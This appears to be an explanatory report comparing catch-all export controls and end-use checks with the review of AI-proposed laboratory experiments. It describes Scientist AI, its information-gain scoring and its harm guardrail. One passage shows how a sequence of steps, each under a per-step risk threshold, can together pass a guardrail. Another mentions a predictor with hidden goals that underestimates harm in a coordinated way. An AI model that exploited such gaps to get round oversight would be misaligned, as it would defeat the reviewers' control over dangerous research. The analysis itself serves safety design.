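# Catch-all export controls and end-use analysis as precedents for reviewing AI-proposed experiments

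## What are catch-all controls, and why compare them with reviewing experiments?

Export controls are laws that require companies, universities and individuals to get their government's permission before they send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons rely mostly on lists of products that exporters must apply for a license to send. Catch-all controls extend that duty to unlisted products when there is reason to believe the buyer wants them for such a weapon.

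Catch-all controls exist because any review that considers items one at a time can miss what they add up to. A weapons program buys many things, most of which a fertilizer plant, a hospital or a machine shop also buys. An official who sees one order at a time can judge each one correctly and still approve every part of a program they would refuse as a whole. Laboratories may soon face the same problem, because AI systems have begun to choose experiments there, basing each choice on the last result. A safety reviewer may find every experiment harmless, but the series may still produce knowledge that the reviewer would never have agreed to produce.

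### Items, lists and licenses

A dual-use item is one with both civilian and weapons uses. The UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives everyday examples such as aluminium alloys, bearings, lasers, computers, machine tools and equipment for making chemicals. To control such items, a government publishes a control list that describes each one in technical detail, and forbids exporting them without a license. In Britain the business ministry decides each application separately, after advice from the foreign and defense ministries. It received 14,849 applications for standard individual licenses in 2025. The applicant has to state who will use the goods (the end user) and what for (the end use). Officials need both because a trading company can pass a machine on to someone else, and a genuine factory can use it for a purpose it never mentioned.

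Governments deliberately keep control lists short. Before adding a dual-use item, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the group of governments that maintains the main nuclear lists, asks whether weapons programs have sought it, whether controlling it is feasible, and whether controlling it would do any good. Members also consider how many suppliers there are and how much of the demand is non-nuclear. An item that factories everywhere buy will tend to fail these tests, however useful it might be to a bomb program.

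Catch-all controls cover items that export control lists leave out. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, the US versions date from the early 1990s and cover widely available goods that a weapons program could still use. CSET distinguishes them from controls on listed items and from controls on named end users, such as a blacklisted chip company. Under a catch-all control, whether an exporter must seek a license depends on the item's intended use.

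### The two supplier groups

In April 1984 several countries began to require licenses for chemicals that could be used to make chemical weapons. A United Nations mission had found that Iraq was using such weapons in its war with Iran, and Iraq had bought many of the materials through legitimate trade. But the new rules differed from country to country, and buyers tried to exploit the differences, according to *20 Years of Australia Group Cooperation* (2005), by Romania's National Agency for Export Controls. Australia proposed that the countries harmonize their rules, and fifteen of them met in Brussels in June 1985. The arrangement became known as the Australia Group, and in 1990 it took on biological weapons as well. When the group held its plenary in Paris in June 2026, it had 42 countries and the European Union as members, and artificial intelligence was among the emerging technologies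 under discussion (Australia Group, 2026).

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is older. India set off a nuclear device in 1974 with the help of Canadian and American technology, and the main nuclear exporters started meeting the next year. Their first guidelines, published in 1978, covered materials and equipment made specially for nuclear use, but not dual-use goods, which officials then called "grey areas". According to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), which draws on British archives, the members had discussed the grey areas without agreeing on any controls, and the group then did not meet for fourteen years, largely because France would not accept inspection of all a customer's nuclear sites as a condition of sale.

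Pakistan's enrichment program was buying mainly dual-use items. A British official of the period, quoted by Stewart, said that treating every grey-area export as if the buyer had a sensitive use in mind would severely penalize British trade, but accepting every end use that sounded reasonable would let some goods slip into weapons work. When Britain decided to stop sales of one such item to Pakistan, it had no working forum in which to raise the matter, so it had to approach the other supplier countries one by one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group met again in March 1991, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program. It adopted guidelines for dual-use goods in 1992 and added a catch-all provision in 2004. In March 2026 it had 48 participating governments by the UK Government's count, including Russia and China but not India.

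Both groups are voluntary, with no treaty behind them, and neither can approve or refuse an export. Members agree on lists and guidelines, then apply them through their own laws and agencies. In the United States, the Commerce Department handles the nuclear dual-use guidelines, according to *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A member can go ahead with an export even when most of the others object. Russia shipped nuclear fuel to India in January 2001 although 32 of the 34 members had declared their opposition. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* cites this shipment as an example of the political calculation involved.

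### A program in pieces

Authorities may see a weapons program only in pieces even when nobody is hiding anything, because different firms make different parts, often in different countries, and the orders arrive over years. A buyer who is hiding something can split the orders further. This splitting causes two separate problems.

One problem is that no reviewer has enough information. An official in one country sees an order but doesn't know about related orders in nearby countries. This was part of the problem in 1984, and again when Britain had to phone around about Pakistan. Governments can reduce it by exchanging information, and members of both groups now tell one another which exports they have refused, which is called denial sharing.

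The other failure would remain even with perfect information. If the law covers only listed items, an official who knows about every order and its purpose still has no ground for stopping the orders for unlisted ones. Before 1992, a buyer could acquire unlisted dual-use goods and use them to build equipment that the nuclear list restricted. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group itself, Iraq did this. A catch-all clause closes this gap by letting officials refuse an unlisted part because of the program it would serve. It doesn't supply the missing information, though, so an official who sees only one order form is hardly better off with a catch-all power than without it.

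### Experiments that an AI proposes

An experiment sequence is a series of experiments in which earlier results shape later experiments. Scientists have always worked this way, but now a machine can choose the next experiment. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) uses the term "self-driving laboratory" only for an automated laboratory that selects, runs and analyzes physical experiments in a closed loop within a defined field. He traces the design to Eve, a robot for early-stage drug discovery. He also warns that such systems could connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions.

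Current AI systems often do less than the term "AI-proposed experiments" suggests. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) reports a campaign in which people designed and prepared a plate of chemical reactions and approved the limits within which an AI agent could work. The agent decided which samples to measure and in what order, analyzed the results, flagged failed samples and ranked the reaction conditions, but it did not synthesize anything. The researchers' next step is to let it pick the next condition, which an operator or approved automation would then prepare.

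In that campaign, people approved a bounded set of measurements in advance, which is already closer to approving a program than an item. They could do this because all the samples were on one plate. In an open-ended sequence, the tenth experiment isn't chosen until the ninth result is in. A weapons program usually works from a design, so a list of what it needs exists somewhere, even if no official has seen it, but an adaptive sequence may have no such list. Access is also widening. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a research roadmap, points out that capable models and remotely accessible laboratories make it easier for non-experts to run sophisticated experiments, and that current biosecurity policy does not address the dual-use concerns this raises.

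### Scientist AI

Most AI systems that run research are agents, meaning that they pursue goals by acting. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative called Scientist AI, a non-agentic AI that would predict and explain but have no goals of its own to pursue by acting. Its lead author, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, now develops the idea at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal. LawZero's *Research* page divides agency into the means to act, the pursuit of goals, and intelligence. LawZero plans to restrict the means and the goals while increasing the intelligence.

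The 2025 design has a world model, which generates theories that might explain the data and gives each a probability, and an inference machine, which answers questions by averaging over those theories. For research, Bengio and colleagues describe a cycle. The system looks for experiments that would best tell the competing theories apart, people carry them out or simulate them, and the new data change the probabilities. "Best" here means the largest expected information gain. For an experiment e, this is the average, over the theories and the outcomes each would predict, of

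log( P(outcome | theory, e) / P(outcome | e) )

An experiment scores zero if all the theories predict the same outcome, because the ratio is then always one, and it scores high if they disagree sharply. To train the component that proposes experiments, the system draws a candidate experiment, then a theory in proportion to its probability, then an outcome from that theory's predictions, and computes the logarithm of the ratio. A neural network learns from many such draws to estimate the gain directly, and a generator learns to propose experiments more often the higher their estimated gain.

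The formula doesn't include harm, so an experiment that settles a dangerous question can score as well as one that settles a benign one. A Scientist AI screens for harm separately, as a guardrail. It estimates the probability that the proposed experiment would violate at least one plausible reading of a safety rule, and rejects the experiment if that probability is above a threshold.

The newest version of the theory is mathematical. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden goals. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and the training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. Both this paper and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) state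 plainly that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse by people. In export terms, a Scientist AI would be an honest supplier, which is worth having but does not show whether the customer will misuse what it receives.

In the 2025 design, the system keeps no memory between questions, because a lasting memory is one of the things that could let hidden goals form. Each question goes to a fresh instance, so a guardrail built this way would assess each experiment in a sequence on its own, like a licensing official with only one form, unless somebody included the earlier experiments in the question. Nothing prevents that, and LawZero's Iulian Serban speaks of Scientist AI examining the "history" of other AI systems as well as their current actions. Somebody would still have to decide how much history to include, and whether it stops at one project or one laboratory.

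Small steps that each stay under a threshold can also add up to a large increase in risk. The 2026 guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set factor compared with staying silent. If the limit is a factor of 1.25 and each of twenty answers multiplies the odds by 1.2, all twenty pass, but together they multiply the odds by about 38. This example is deliberately unfavorable. A good predictor with access to the whole history might detect where the steps were heading and attribute more of the harm to the early ones, but it could not do this with access to only the current step.

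### The comparison

The correspondence between the two kinds of review is easiest to see side by side.

| Export control | AI-proposed research | What the reviewer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Experiment | What it could contribute to, together with the others |
| Buyer | Laboratory | Who will have the result, and what else they are working on |
| End use | Research aim | Whether the stated purpose explains the request |
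| License | Approval | How far the permission extends, and what would end it |

The comparison is imperfect in some respects. Customs officers can hold a crate at the border, but an experiment produces knowledge, which is easy to copy and hard to take back. A buyer normally knows what it is building, while a laboratory following an AI's suggestions may not know where they lead. Even so, governments have spent decades judging ordinary-looking requests by the purpose behind them, and laboratories have barely begun to do so. That experience is useful only if we can establish reasonably well how effective the controls were, taking into account their mistakes and their burden on legitimate trade, and which parts of them would still work for reviewing experiments.

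## What makes an unlisted item subject to control?

Whether an unlisted item is controlled depends on what the exporter or the government knows or suspects about the buyer. A company may be free to ship a pump on Monday but need a license to ship the same pump to the same buyer on Tuesday, because the ministry sent it a letter in between. Governments largely agree on which connections to a weapon count, but they differ more on how sure an exporter must be before it has any duty.

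### How the clauses spread

American officials realized in the 1970s that weapons makers could still buy common products that needed no license, according to *"Catch All" Controls*, a speech by Nilsson (2000), then an export policy analyst at the Commerce Department. They began in the early 1980s by controlling any item intended for a nuclear end use, which covered reactors and their fuel as well as bombs. Around the time of the Gulf War, the United States discovered that Iraq had used low-level dual-use goods to make chemical weapons, biological weapons, and missiles. The Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative of 1990 extended the end-use rule to all three. This expansion fits the early-1990s date that CSET gives for American catch-all controls.

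This happened while the control lists were shrinking. The Commerce Department processed 175,000 individual licenses in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999, mostly because the end of the Cold War had removed the reason for many controls. Nilsson presented the initiative, which controlled unlisted goods according to their use, as a counterweight to the shorter lists. By 2000 more than 95 percent of American exports were unlisted, so in principle the rule applied to almost all of them.

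Few other countries had anything similar at first. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a report for the US Congress, names only Germany and Japan as having a knowledge test that applied to any product. Britain's *Dual-Use and Related Goods (Export Control) Regulations 1995* went further, covering goods about which the exporter merely had grounds for suspicion.

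The supplier groups adopted catch-all clauses later. The Australia Group adopted one in June 2002, the first in any such group's public guidelines, and announced it in *New measures to fight the spread of Chemical and Biological Weapons*. According to officials cited in *Australia Group Concludes New Chem-Bio Control Measures* (Brugger, 2002), the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters had given members a reason to finish work already under way. The United States and most other members already had catch-all laws, so the clause mainly obliged newer members to adopt them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted its own version at its 2004 plenary in Göteborg.

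That version is now paragraph 5 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), known as the Part 2 guidelines. Under it, members should require authorization for unlisted items that "are or may be intended, in their entirety or in part" for a "nuclear explosive activity".

The word "intended" in this formula makes the buyer's plan the test, not the item's capability, so a lathe doesn't need a license just because it could shape bomb parts. "Or may be" widens the control by lowering the standard of proof, since a possible intention is enough. "In their entirety or in part" widens it further, so a buyer can't avoid it by pointing to a genuine civilian use. The clause still applies if a civilian factory keeps most of a shipment and passes the rest to a weapons program, or if a machine does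 civilian work on most days and weapons work on the others.

The guidelines also define "nuclear explosive activity" broadly, to include research, design, testing and maintenance for any nuclear explosive device or its components. In one respect, paragraph 5 is still narrower than the rule for listed items. Members should refuse listed items for bombs and for nuclear fuel plants not under international inspection, but paragraph 5 mentions only explosive activity. An official relying on paragraph 5 alone would have to connect an uninspected enrichment plant with a weapon before controlling an unlisted part for it. National laws can be broader, as the American rule of the early 1980s was.

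### What the exporter knows or suspects

Paragraph 5 does not specify who has to know about the intention, so each member decides this in its own licensing law. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) are more specific. Exporters need a license once the government has informed them that an unlisted item may be intended for chemical or biological weapons. Exporters who are aware of such an intention without being told must report it to the government, which then decides whether to require a license.

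Article 4 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) takes the same approach to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them. The government can act if the items "are or may be intended" for such a use, but the exporter has to report them only once it is aware that they "are intended" for one. A company that thinks its customer might be supplying a missile program, but isn't sure, has no duty to report it under the common rule. Member states may pass national laws that also require a license where the exporter has "grounds for suspecting" a weapons use. Ireland did this under the previous regulation, in its *Control of Exports (Dual Use Items) Order, 2009*.

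Britain kept the two EU triggers after leaving the Union, and it has its own suspicion test in Article 6 of the Export Control Order 2008 (*Part 2 Export and Transfer Controls*, 2019). Exporters with grounds for suspecting a weapons use may not ship without a license unless they have made "all reasonable enquiries" and are satisfied that the goods will not be put to that use. The Order therefore lets exporters resolve their own suspicions, but the government's guidance, *Military end use controls*, is stricter and requires exporters who suspect a weapons use to notify the licensing office.

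American law defines knowledge broadly instead of having a separate trigger for suspicion. In 1994 the nuclear rule covered an exporter who "knows or has reason to know", while the chemical, biological and missile rules covered only one who "knows". By 2000, according to Nilsson, knowing included having reason to believe. The Export Administration Regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials may infer that awareness from an exporter's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of the facts.

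| Rule | The government informs the exporter | The exporter knows | The exporter only suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group guidelines | Exporter needs a license | Exporter reports it and the government decides | No duty |
| European Union | Exporter needs a license | Exporter reports it and the government decides | No common duty, but member states may add one |
| United Kingdom | Exporter needs a license | Exporter reports it and the government decides | Exporter needs a license unless reasonable enquiries remove the doubt |
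| United States | Exporter needs a license | Exporter needs a license, and a high probability counts as knowledge | No separate trigger, but a red flag obliges the exporter to ask |

Suppose an exporter thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a furnace will end up in a missile factory. The laws don't define their terms numerically, but that estimate surely doesn't amount to awareness that the furnace is intended for missiles, so the exporter would have no obligation under the EU's common rule. The estimate probably isn't a "high probability" in the American sense either, though whatever raised the doubt may well be a red flag. In Britain, the same estimate looks like grounds for suspicion, so the exporter would have to delay the shipment.

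The rules cover people as well as goods. British controls apply to anyone acting in the United Kingdom and to British persons anywhere, according to *End use controls applying to WMD related items including technical help*. The American initiative prohibits US persons from knowingly assisting a weapons program, even with items that have never been in the United States.

### Inform notices

A government can require a license for a particular unlisted export by sending the exporter an inform notice. Once the notice arrives, the exporter needs the license regardless of what they know or think about the customer.

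In the United States, these notices began after exporters complained that they had no way of knowing which buyers worried the government. Several agencies then set up a joint review to tell them. According to Nilsson, the Commerce Department can answer one exporter's question about a sale by letter, or it can publish a buyer's name in the Federal Register, the government's daily record of rule changes, which counts as notice to all exporters.

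Firms complained that the government sent the letters to only some exporters, who lost sales to a suspect customer that unwarned rivals could still make. Commerce officials admitted to the Office of Technology Assessment that this had sometimes happened and said they would improve matters. But publishing every name could alert buyers that they were being watched and put intelligence sources at risk. Front companies could also close and reopen under other names, and some of the suspicions would be wrong.

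In the EU, a catch-all notice binds exporters only in the member state that issued it, so the same goods can still leave from another, as Bauer and Bromley (2019) point out in *Detecting, Investigating and Prosecuting Export Control Violations*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Under the 2021 regulation, a state that imposes a catch-all requirement has to alert its own customs service and give the other states the relevant details of the items and end users, unless it considers the case too sensitive. The other states have to give this information "due consideration", but they don't have to apply the same requirement.

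Officials may not learn about a buyer until the goods are at the border. A member state with information that might justify a notice can hold the shipment while it consults the responsible licensing authority. That authority has ten working days to reply, or thirty in exceptional cases. If it doesn't reply, the state must release the goods immediately.

A government can also apply a control only where it has informed the exporter of a risk. Britain does this in a newer control against the diversion of goods to countries under sanctions, described in *Sanctions end use controls guidance for businesses*. This is much easier for companies to follow, but it covers only risks that officials have already found.

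### The duty to report and denial sharing

A duty to report can give officials information they don't have. Defenders of the American rule gave the Office of Technology Assessment an example. A supplier might realize from an order for ordinary parts that a military research institute was enriching uranium, but feel no obligation to mention it because the parts weren't on any list. The government would want to learn about the program even more than it would want to stop the sale.

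Denial sharing extends one government's refusal to others, but this protection is weakest for unlisted items. Under the Australia Group's "no undercut" policy, a member that receives an application for essentially the same export as one that another member has refused must consult that member before approving it. It can still approve the export afterward. The policy doesn't cover unlisted items, because the group's guidelines expressly exclude refusals under national catch-all clauses. Both the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group only encourage their members to share information about catch-all refusals, probably because these refusals often rest on intelligence about a particular buyer, which governments are reluctant to share.

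The European Union goes further by applying its consultation rules to unlisted items. A state that refuses a license has to notify the other member states and the European Commission. Before any other state approves an export, it has to check the refusals still in force for an "essentially identical transaction", meaning one that involves an item with essentially the same technical characteristics and the same end user or consignee. If it finds a possible match, it asks the refusing state, which normally has ten working days to say whether the two transactions are essentially identical. If the refusing state doesn't reply in time, it is taken to have said that they aren't. A state that then decides to approve the export has to notify the others and explain why. Refusals don't expire automatically, but the state that issued them has to review them every three years, and at the third review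 it has to give its reasons for keeping them.

These rules compare one transaction with another, so they have the same weakness as item-by-item review. If Germany refuses a buyer a pump and the buyer then orders a furnace in Spain, the duty to consult doesn't arise, because the two transactions aren't essentially identical. Bauer and Bromley similarly criticize the system because states share denials mainly to find matching transactions, and not to warn one another about problematic exporters. In a British case about aircraft parts for Iran, the authorities blocked one company's shipments in 2010 over fears of diversion, and the people involved later traded through the Netherlands. The study suggests that better information sharing might have prevented this. The 2021 regulation allows states to exchange data on sensitive end users and on those involved in suspicious procurement, but doesn't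 require it.

### Does a knowledge test reward not asking?

A duty that depends on knowledge gives exporters a reason not to ask what a machine is for, because the answer may stop a sale they might otherwise be able to make. The duty is also vague, because a conscientious company can't easily tell how much it needs to ask.

American companies made a broader case against the tests in the early 1990s, which the Office of Technology Assessment set out. They said the rule forced virtually every exporter to do the government's intelligence work by setting up a costly program to investigate its customers. Honest firms faced legal liability, they argued, while criminal ones would not apply for licenses at all. They also said that firms that obeyed the rule were at a disadvantage because many other honest firms had never heard of it. And if foreign suppliers sold the same goods freely, the weapons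 program would get them anyway.

The Office of Technology Assessment described abolishing the tests as one option for Congress. The National Association of Manufacturers had drafted a bill that would have replaced them with a single published list of every product, country and end user for which an exporter needed a license. Except in emergencies, nothing would have stayed on the list unless the other significant supplier countries agreed to equivalent controls. Exporters would have known exactly when they needed a license, but so would the buyers they were not supposed to supply. The bill also appeared to leave licensing officials no room to act on classified or last-minute information, which is often the kind they have about a front company.

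Compromises were also possible. Congress could have kept only the inform notice. The government could still have stopped sales it knew about, but it would have lost the reports expected from companies. Germany, whose own rule was broad, was apparently willing to accept this in negotiations over the common European rule. Alternatively, the government could have drawn up a second list of products that were useful to weapons programs but not important enough to need a license every time, and applied the knowledge test only to those. This would have exempted makers of ordinary products such as light bulbs from the test.

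The United States kept the tests and explained them better in guidance the Commerce Department issued in December 1993. Exporters had no duty to verify what a customer told them unless there was a red flag, in which case they had to ask about it. If the answer explained the suspicious circumstances, they could go ahead. Otherwise, they should hold the sale, tell the department and wait. The guidance also warned that "self-blinding", or deliberately keeping bad news from reaching the company, would not protect it from liability, and that what one employee knew could count as the knowledge of the whole firm.

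This removes much of the incentive not to ask. The British suspicion test does too, because an exporter with suspicions can't ship without a license until they have made enquiries. The EU regulation is weaker. It expects companies to screen their transactions, but the weapons clause simply refers to an exporter who is "aware". A neighboring clause on unlisted surveillance technology refers to awareness according to the exporter's "due diligence findings", which implies that the exporter has made some checks.

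The fear that the rule would punish innocent firms was probably exaggerated, since as of 1994 no company appeared to have been penalized for failing to apply for a license for something it allegedly knew about. The lack of penalties also suggests that careless exporters had little to fear.

The rules on willful blindness are aimed at exporters who ignore red flags, but a competent buyer will try not to raise any. An American exporter who sees no red flags may take the buyer's word. The government can send that exporter an inform notice, but only if it has found out about the buyer in some other way. A laboratory would have the same problem if it had to refer an experiment for review only when its own staff noticed something wrong.

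### Proof in court

Catch-all cases are rare in European courts, according to Bauer and Bromley, mostly because of how the clauses work. Prosecutors have to connect an ordinary product with a weapons program in another country, whose government is unlikely to supply the evidence. Intelligence services may have it, but they may not want to reveal it in court, and they may prefer to watch a network or disrupt it quietly. Judges seldom see such cases and may need to learn how a catch-all control works before they can apply it.

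Knowledge is the hardest element to prove. Some countries, including Germany and Britain, have strict-liability offenses, for which prosecutors need not show that the exporter knew the law. This helps less when an exporter is charged with failing to report a weapons use it was aware of, because the duty to report arises from that awareness. A case is generally easier if the government had informed the exporter, but prosecutors have still struggled to prove that a notice arrived, that it was precise enough, or that a particular person in the company had read it.

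In a German case, a group of businessmen supplied valves in 2010 and 2011 to the company responsible for building Iran's heavy-water reactor at Arak, and declared the shipments as exports to Azerbaijan and Turkey. BAFA, the German export control office, had warned the main defendant by letter and telephone about Iranian procurement efforts and the catch-all rule. He replied that he had received no relevant inquiries, although he had already signed supply contracts and sent samples. BAFA believed him and never sent a formal notice.

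At the trial the defendants argued that without such a notice nobody had told them the exports needed permission. The court convicted them in 2013 and sentenced one to four years in prison. The Federal Court of Justice then held that the informal letters and calls had given the exporter enough notice. The Iranian company was also named in the EU's embargo, which gave the prosecutors an advantage that many catch-all cases lack. Even so, part of the case depended on what an official had said on the telephone and whether the office could prove it. Bauer and Bromley therefore advise licensing offices to send clear notices and record every contact with an exporter, because they may need this evidence in court.

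Even after a formal notice, a case can take years. The Dutch government sent one to Euroturbine, a supplier of gas turbines, in February 2009, after intelligence reports linked its Iranian customers to sensitive work. The company kept delivering parts through affiliates abroad. Police arrested the director and two employees in 2010, but the trial began only in 2018, largely because investigators had to reconstruct the deals across several countries. The defendants challenged the legality of the catch-all control and how officials had used it. In February 2019 the court rejected both arguments and fined the company €500,000. It sentenced the director to twelve months in prison, eleven of them suspended.

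## How do officials judge whether a stated end use is credible?

A licensing official has to decide before anything ships whether the buyer's explanation is good enough. That decision is a judgment about risk, whereas a prosecutor has to prove what an exporter knew. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's Part 2 guidelines, members should not authorize the transfer of a listed dual-use item when there is "an unacceptable risk of diversion" to a bomb program or an uninspected nuclear fuel plant. The guidelines don't define how much risk is unacceptable. An official may therefore refuse a buyer who has done nothing wrong, or approve one they don't entirely trust.

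### An application in Britain

A British exporter has to name the end user and the end use, and supply technical specifications detailed enough for government experts to tell whether the goods are on a control list. The business ministry first sorts the applications, and a Technical Assessment Unit checks how the exporter has classified the goods. According to the UK Government, 2,865 of the 15,010 decisions on standard individual licenses in 2025 were that the exporter didn't need one. A Licensing Intelligence Team then makes further checks, and a Licensing Unit reviews the file before consulting other departments.

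The foreign ministry considers the proposed use, the user and the situation in the destination country. It can ask its country specialists and embassies, and uses press reports and information from non-governmental organizations. The defense ministry considers whether anyone could use the goods against British or allied forces, and consults security and intelligence specialists. The two ministries jointly lead on assessing the risk that the goods will be diverted to a different user or use. For some nuclear and chemical goods, the energy ministry must obtain documents from other governments before it makes a recommendation.

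Officials can ask the exporter for more information. If a department recommends refusal, the departments meet to discuss the case, and the business ministry decides. A refused applicant can appeal to a senior official who took no part in the decision and will consider new evidence.

Diversion is by far the most common reason for refusal. Officials cited it in 437 of the 508 refusals of individual licenses in 2025, though they often cite several grounds at once. In most refusals, then, they doubted where the goods would go or what the recipient would do with them.

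An exporter can also ask about a customer before applying for a license. The government's End-User Advisory Service answered 9,827 such enquiries in 2025 and sent 1,085 letters expressing concern, about one for every nine enquiries. The letter recommends that the exporter apply for a license. If an exporter doesn't receive a letter, it means only that officials currently have no concerns about the customer, not that they have found the customer reliable.

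### The two tests of fit

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines list the factors officials should weigh. Officials consider whether the buyer's country has joined a nonproliferation treaty and accepts international inspection of its nuclear activities, whether it has nuclear plants outside that inspection, how its government behaves, and whether its export controls are too weak to stop the goods from being re-exported. They also consider whether the buyer has purchased goods clandestinely, been refused an export before, or diverted an earlier shipment. Other factors are whether the item would go to a plant that enriches uranium or reprocesses spent fuel, and whether it might reach terrorists.

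An official could answer all of these questions without examining the buyer's explanation. To test the explanation itself, the official can also ask whether the item is appropriate for the stated end use and whether that end use is appropriate for the end user. The factors formally apply to listed items, but neither question depends on a control list, so an official can ask both about any product.

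Suppose that embroidery machines needed an export license, which they don't, and that a British firm applied to send two to a school uniform maker. The stated use is sewing badges onto blazers. An embroidery machine can do that, so the application passes the first test. For the second test, the official looks for signs that the company really makes uniforms with badges, such as a catalog, a workshop and schools among its customers.

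If the form had said that the embroidery machines were for dyeing cloth, the application would fail the first test, even though a clothing company might sensibly dye cloth. If the buyer were a dental clinic, the application would pass the first test and fail the second. It helps to keep the two questions separate, because an official who asked only whether a clothing company might want an embroidery machine would say yes, and might never notice that the machine couldn't do the job on the form.

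Now suppose the order is for forty machines. The answers to both questions stay the same, but the order no longer makes sense. If one machine sews 300 badges a day and the company sells 600 a day, it needs two machines, but forty could sew 12,000. The company may have won a contract to supply every school in the country, which it can show the official. Or it may be planning to resell the other thirty-eight machines to a buyer it hasn't named.

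The guidelines' list of factors doesn't mention quantity, so an official has to consider it as part of whether the item is appropriate for the use. American guidance is more explicit. *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses dual-use exports, gives the example of an order for enough parts to service a hundred pieces of military equipment when the exporter knows that the country has only two. It also considers whether an item suits the destination country, since equipment for making semiconductors would be of little use in a country with no electronics industry.

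### Why a poor fit leads to questions

Failing a test of fit is usually a reason to ask questions and only sometimes a reason to refuse. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 applications hide a weapons use. Suppose also that 2 percent of honest applicants fail the test, because they filled in the form carelessly or have an unusual business, and that only 30 percent of dishonest applicants fail, because most have prepared a plausible story. Then 2,028 applications fail, of which 30 are dishonest. Failing the test raises the chance of a hidden weapons use from 0.1 percent to about 1.5 percent, so if an official refused every application that failed, more than 98 percent of those refusals would be mistaken.

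Passing is even less informative. Of the 97,972 applications that pass, 70 are dishonest, so passing lowers the chance of a hidden purpose only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,400. These numbers are invented, but the pattern will hold wherever weapons buyers are rare and have time to prepare their answers.

The buyer's history can help with the cases that pass. A company that diverted its last shipment is a bad risk even if its explanation for the next one is perfect. But a new company has no history, whether it is an honest start-up or a front.

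### Red flags

A licensing official rarely meets the customer, but the exporter's sales staff often do, and they would notice many red flags that no one else would. For example, a customer may want a product without knowing how it performs, turn down the installation and training that buyers normally ask for, or offer cash for an expensive machine that most buyers would finance. The final address may belong to a freight company, or the customer may order equipment for a 120-volt supply when the stated destination uses 220 volts. The Bureau of Industry and Security also gives an example similar to the dental clinic, a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers.

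The list now has 29 entries, and most of those after the first dozen deal with advanced chips and computing. Some of these cover orders that contradict the customer's assurance. For example, if a customer promises not to make advanced chips but orders equipment that factories use almost exclusively to make them, the exporter has to resolve the contradiction before going ahead. Another entry covers a factory connected by a bridge or tunnel to a building where advanced chips are made. The rules treat the two buildings as one facility unless the bureau has advised otherwise.

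Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A customer may decline installation because its own engineers can do it, or pay cash because its bank is slow. The signs are useful because they take little effort to check and give the exporter a specific question to ask. The bureau warns that its examples don't cover everything.

### End-user statements

Before members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group authorize the export of a listed dual-use item, they should obtain a written statement from the end user specifying the uses and where they will take place. They should also obtain an explicit written assurance that neither the item nor any replica of it will be used in a nuclear explosive or an uninspected fuel plant. Covering replicas matters because a buyer could keep the original machine in a civilian factory and build copies for a weapons program. If the buyer's country doesn't follow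 the guidelines, the supplier should also require its own consent before anyone passes the item to a third country.

A signed end-use statement is poor evidence of honesty, because a buyer who intends to deceive the supplier will sign one too. The statement is still useful because it commits the buyer to specific claims. Officials can visit the stated address and look for the stated use, and a false answer may later help show that the buyer planned the deception.

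Governments can also attach conditions to a license, but departments don't always agree on whether these add anything to the exporter's own assurances. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked into complaints from other departments that the bureau had removed conditions without consulting them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) reports that the bureau acknowledged doing so for five licenses. The bureau said that the conditions on three of them only repeated assurances the exporter had already given, and that those on the other two concerned items or uses outside the transaction. The other departments considered the conditions critical to reducing security risks and said that drafting them took considerable effort.

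### Visits before and after shipment

Officials can also visit the buyer before the goods leave, in a pre-license check, to establish that the buyer is genuine. A visitor can see whether the uniform company has a workshop, employs people who sew and has room for forty machines, but not what will happen to the machines after delivery.

In a post-shipment verification, an officer visits the end user to account for the goods and confirm that they are being used as promised. The visit provides direct evidence that documents can't, but only for one place on one day. It also works better for a machine, which should still be there, than for a material that the buyer has already used up. In the American system, specialists notify the foreign government, the company or both before a check, which gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare.

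The visiting officer recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is complying, and "unfavorable" means there are signs it isn't. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the company refused entry or nobody could find the company or the goods. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) counted 676 checks relating to Russia and Belarus in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years. Of these, 544 were favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified.

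The 80 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of how many buyers were honest. The bureau's specialists were trying to select risky shipments, which should make the result look worse than trade in general, but they had no common method for doing so. One searched transactions up to 12 months old while another went back five years, none carried out a risk assessment, and most of those the auditors interviewed didn't know or use the bureau's main targeting guidance. The ratings are also hard to verify. Of the 157 checks the auditors examined, 111 lacked supporting records in the case system. For seven of those, the specialists couldn't find any documents, including the report of the visit.

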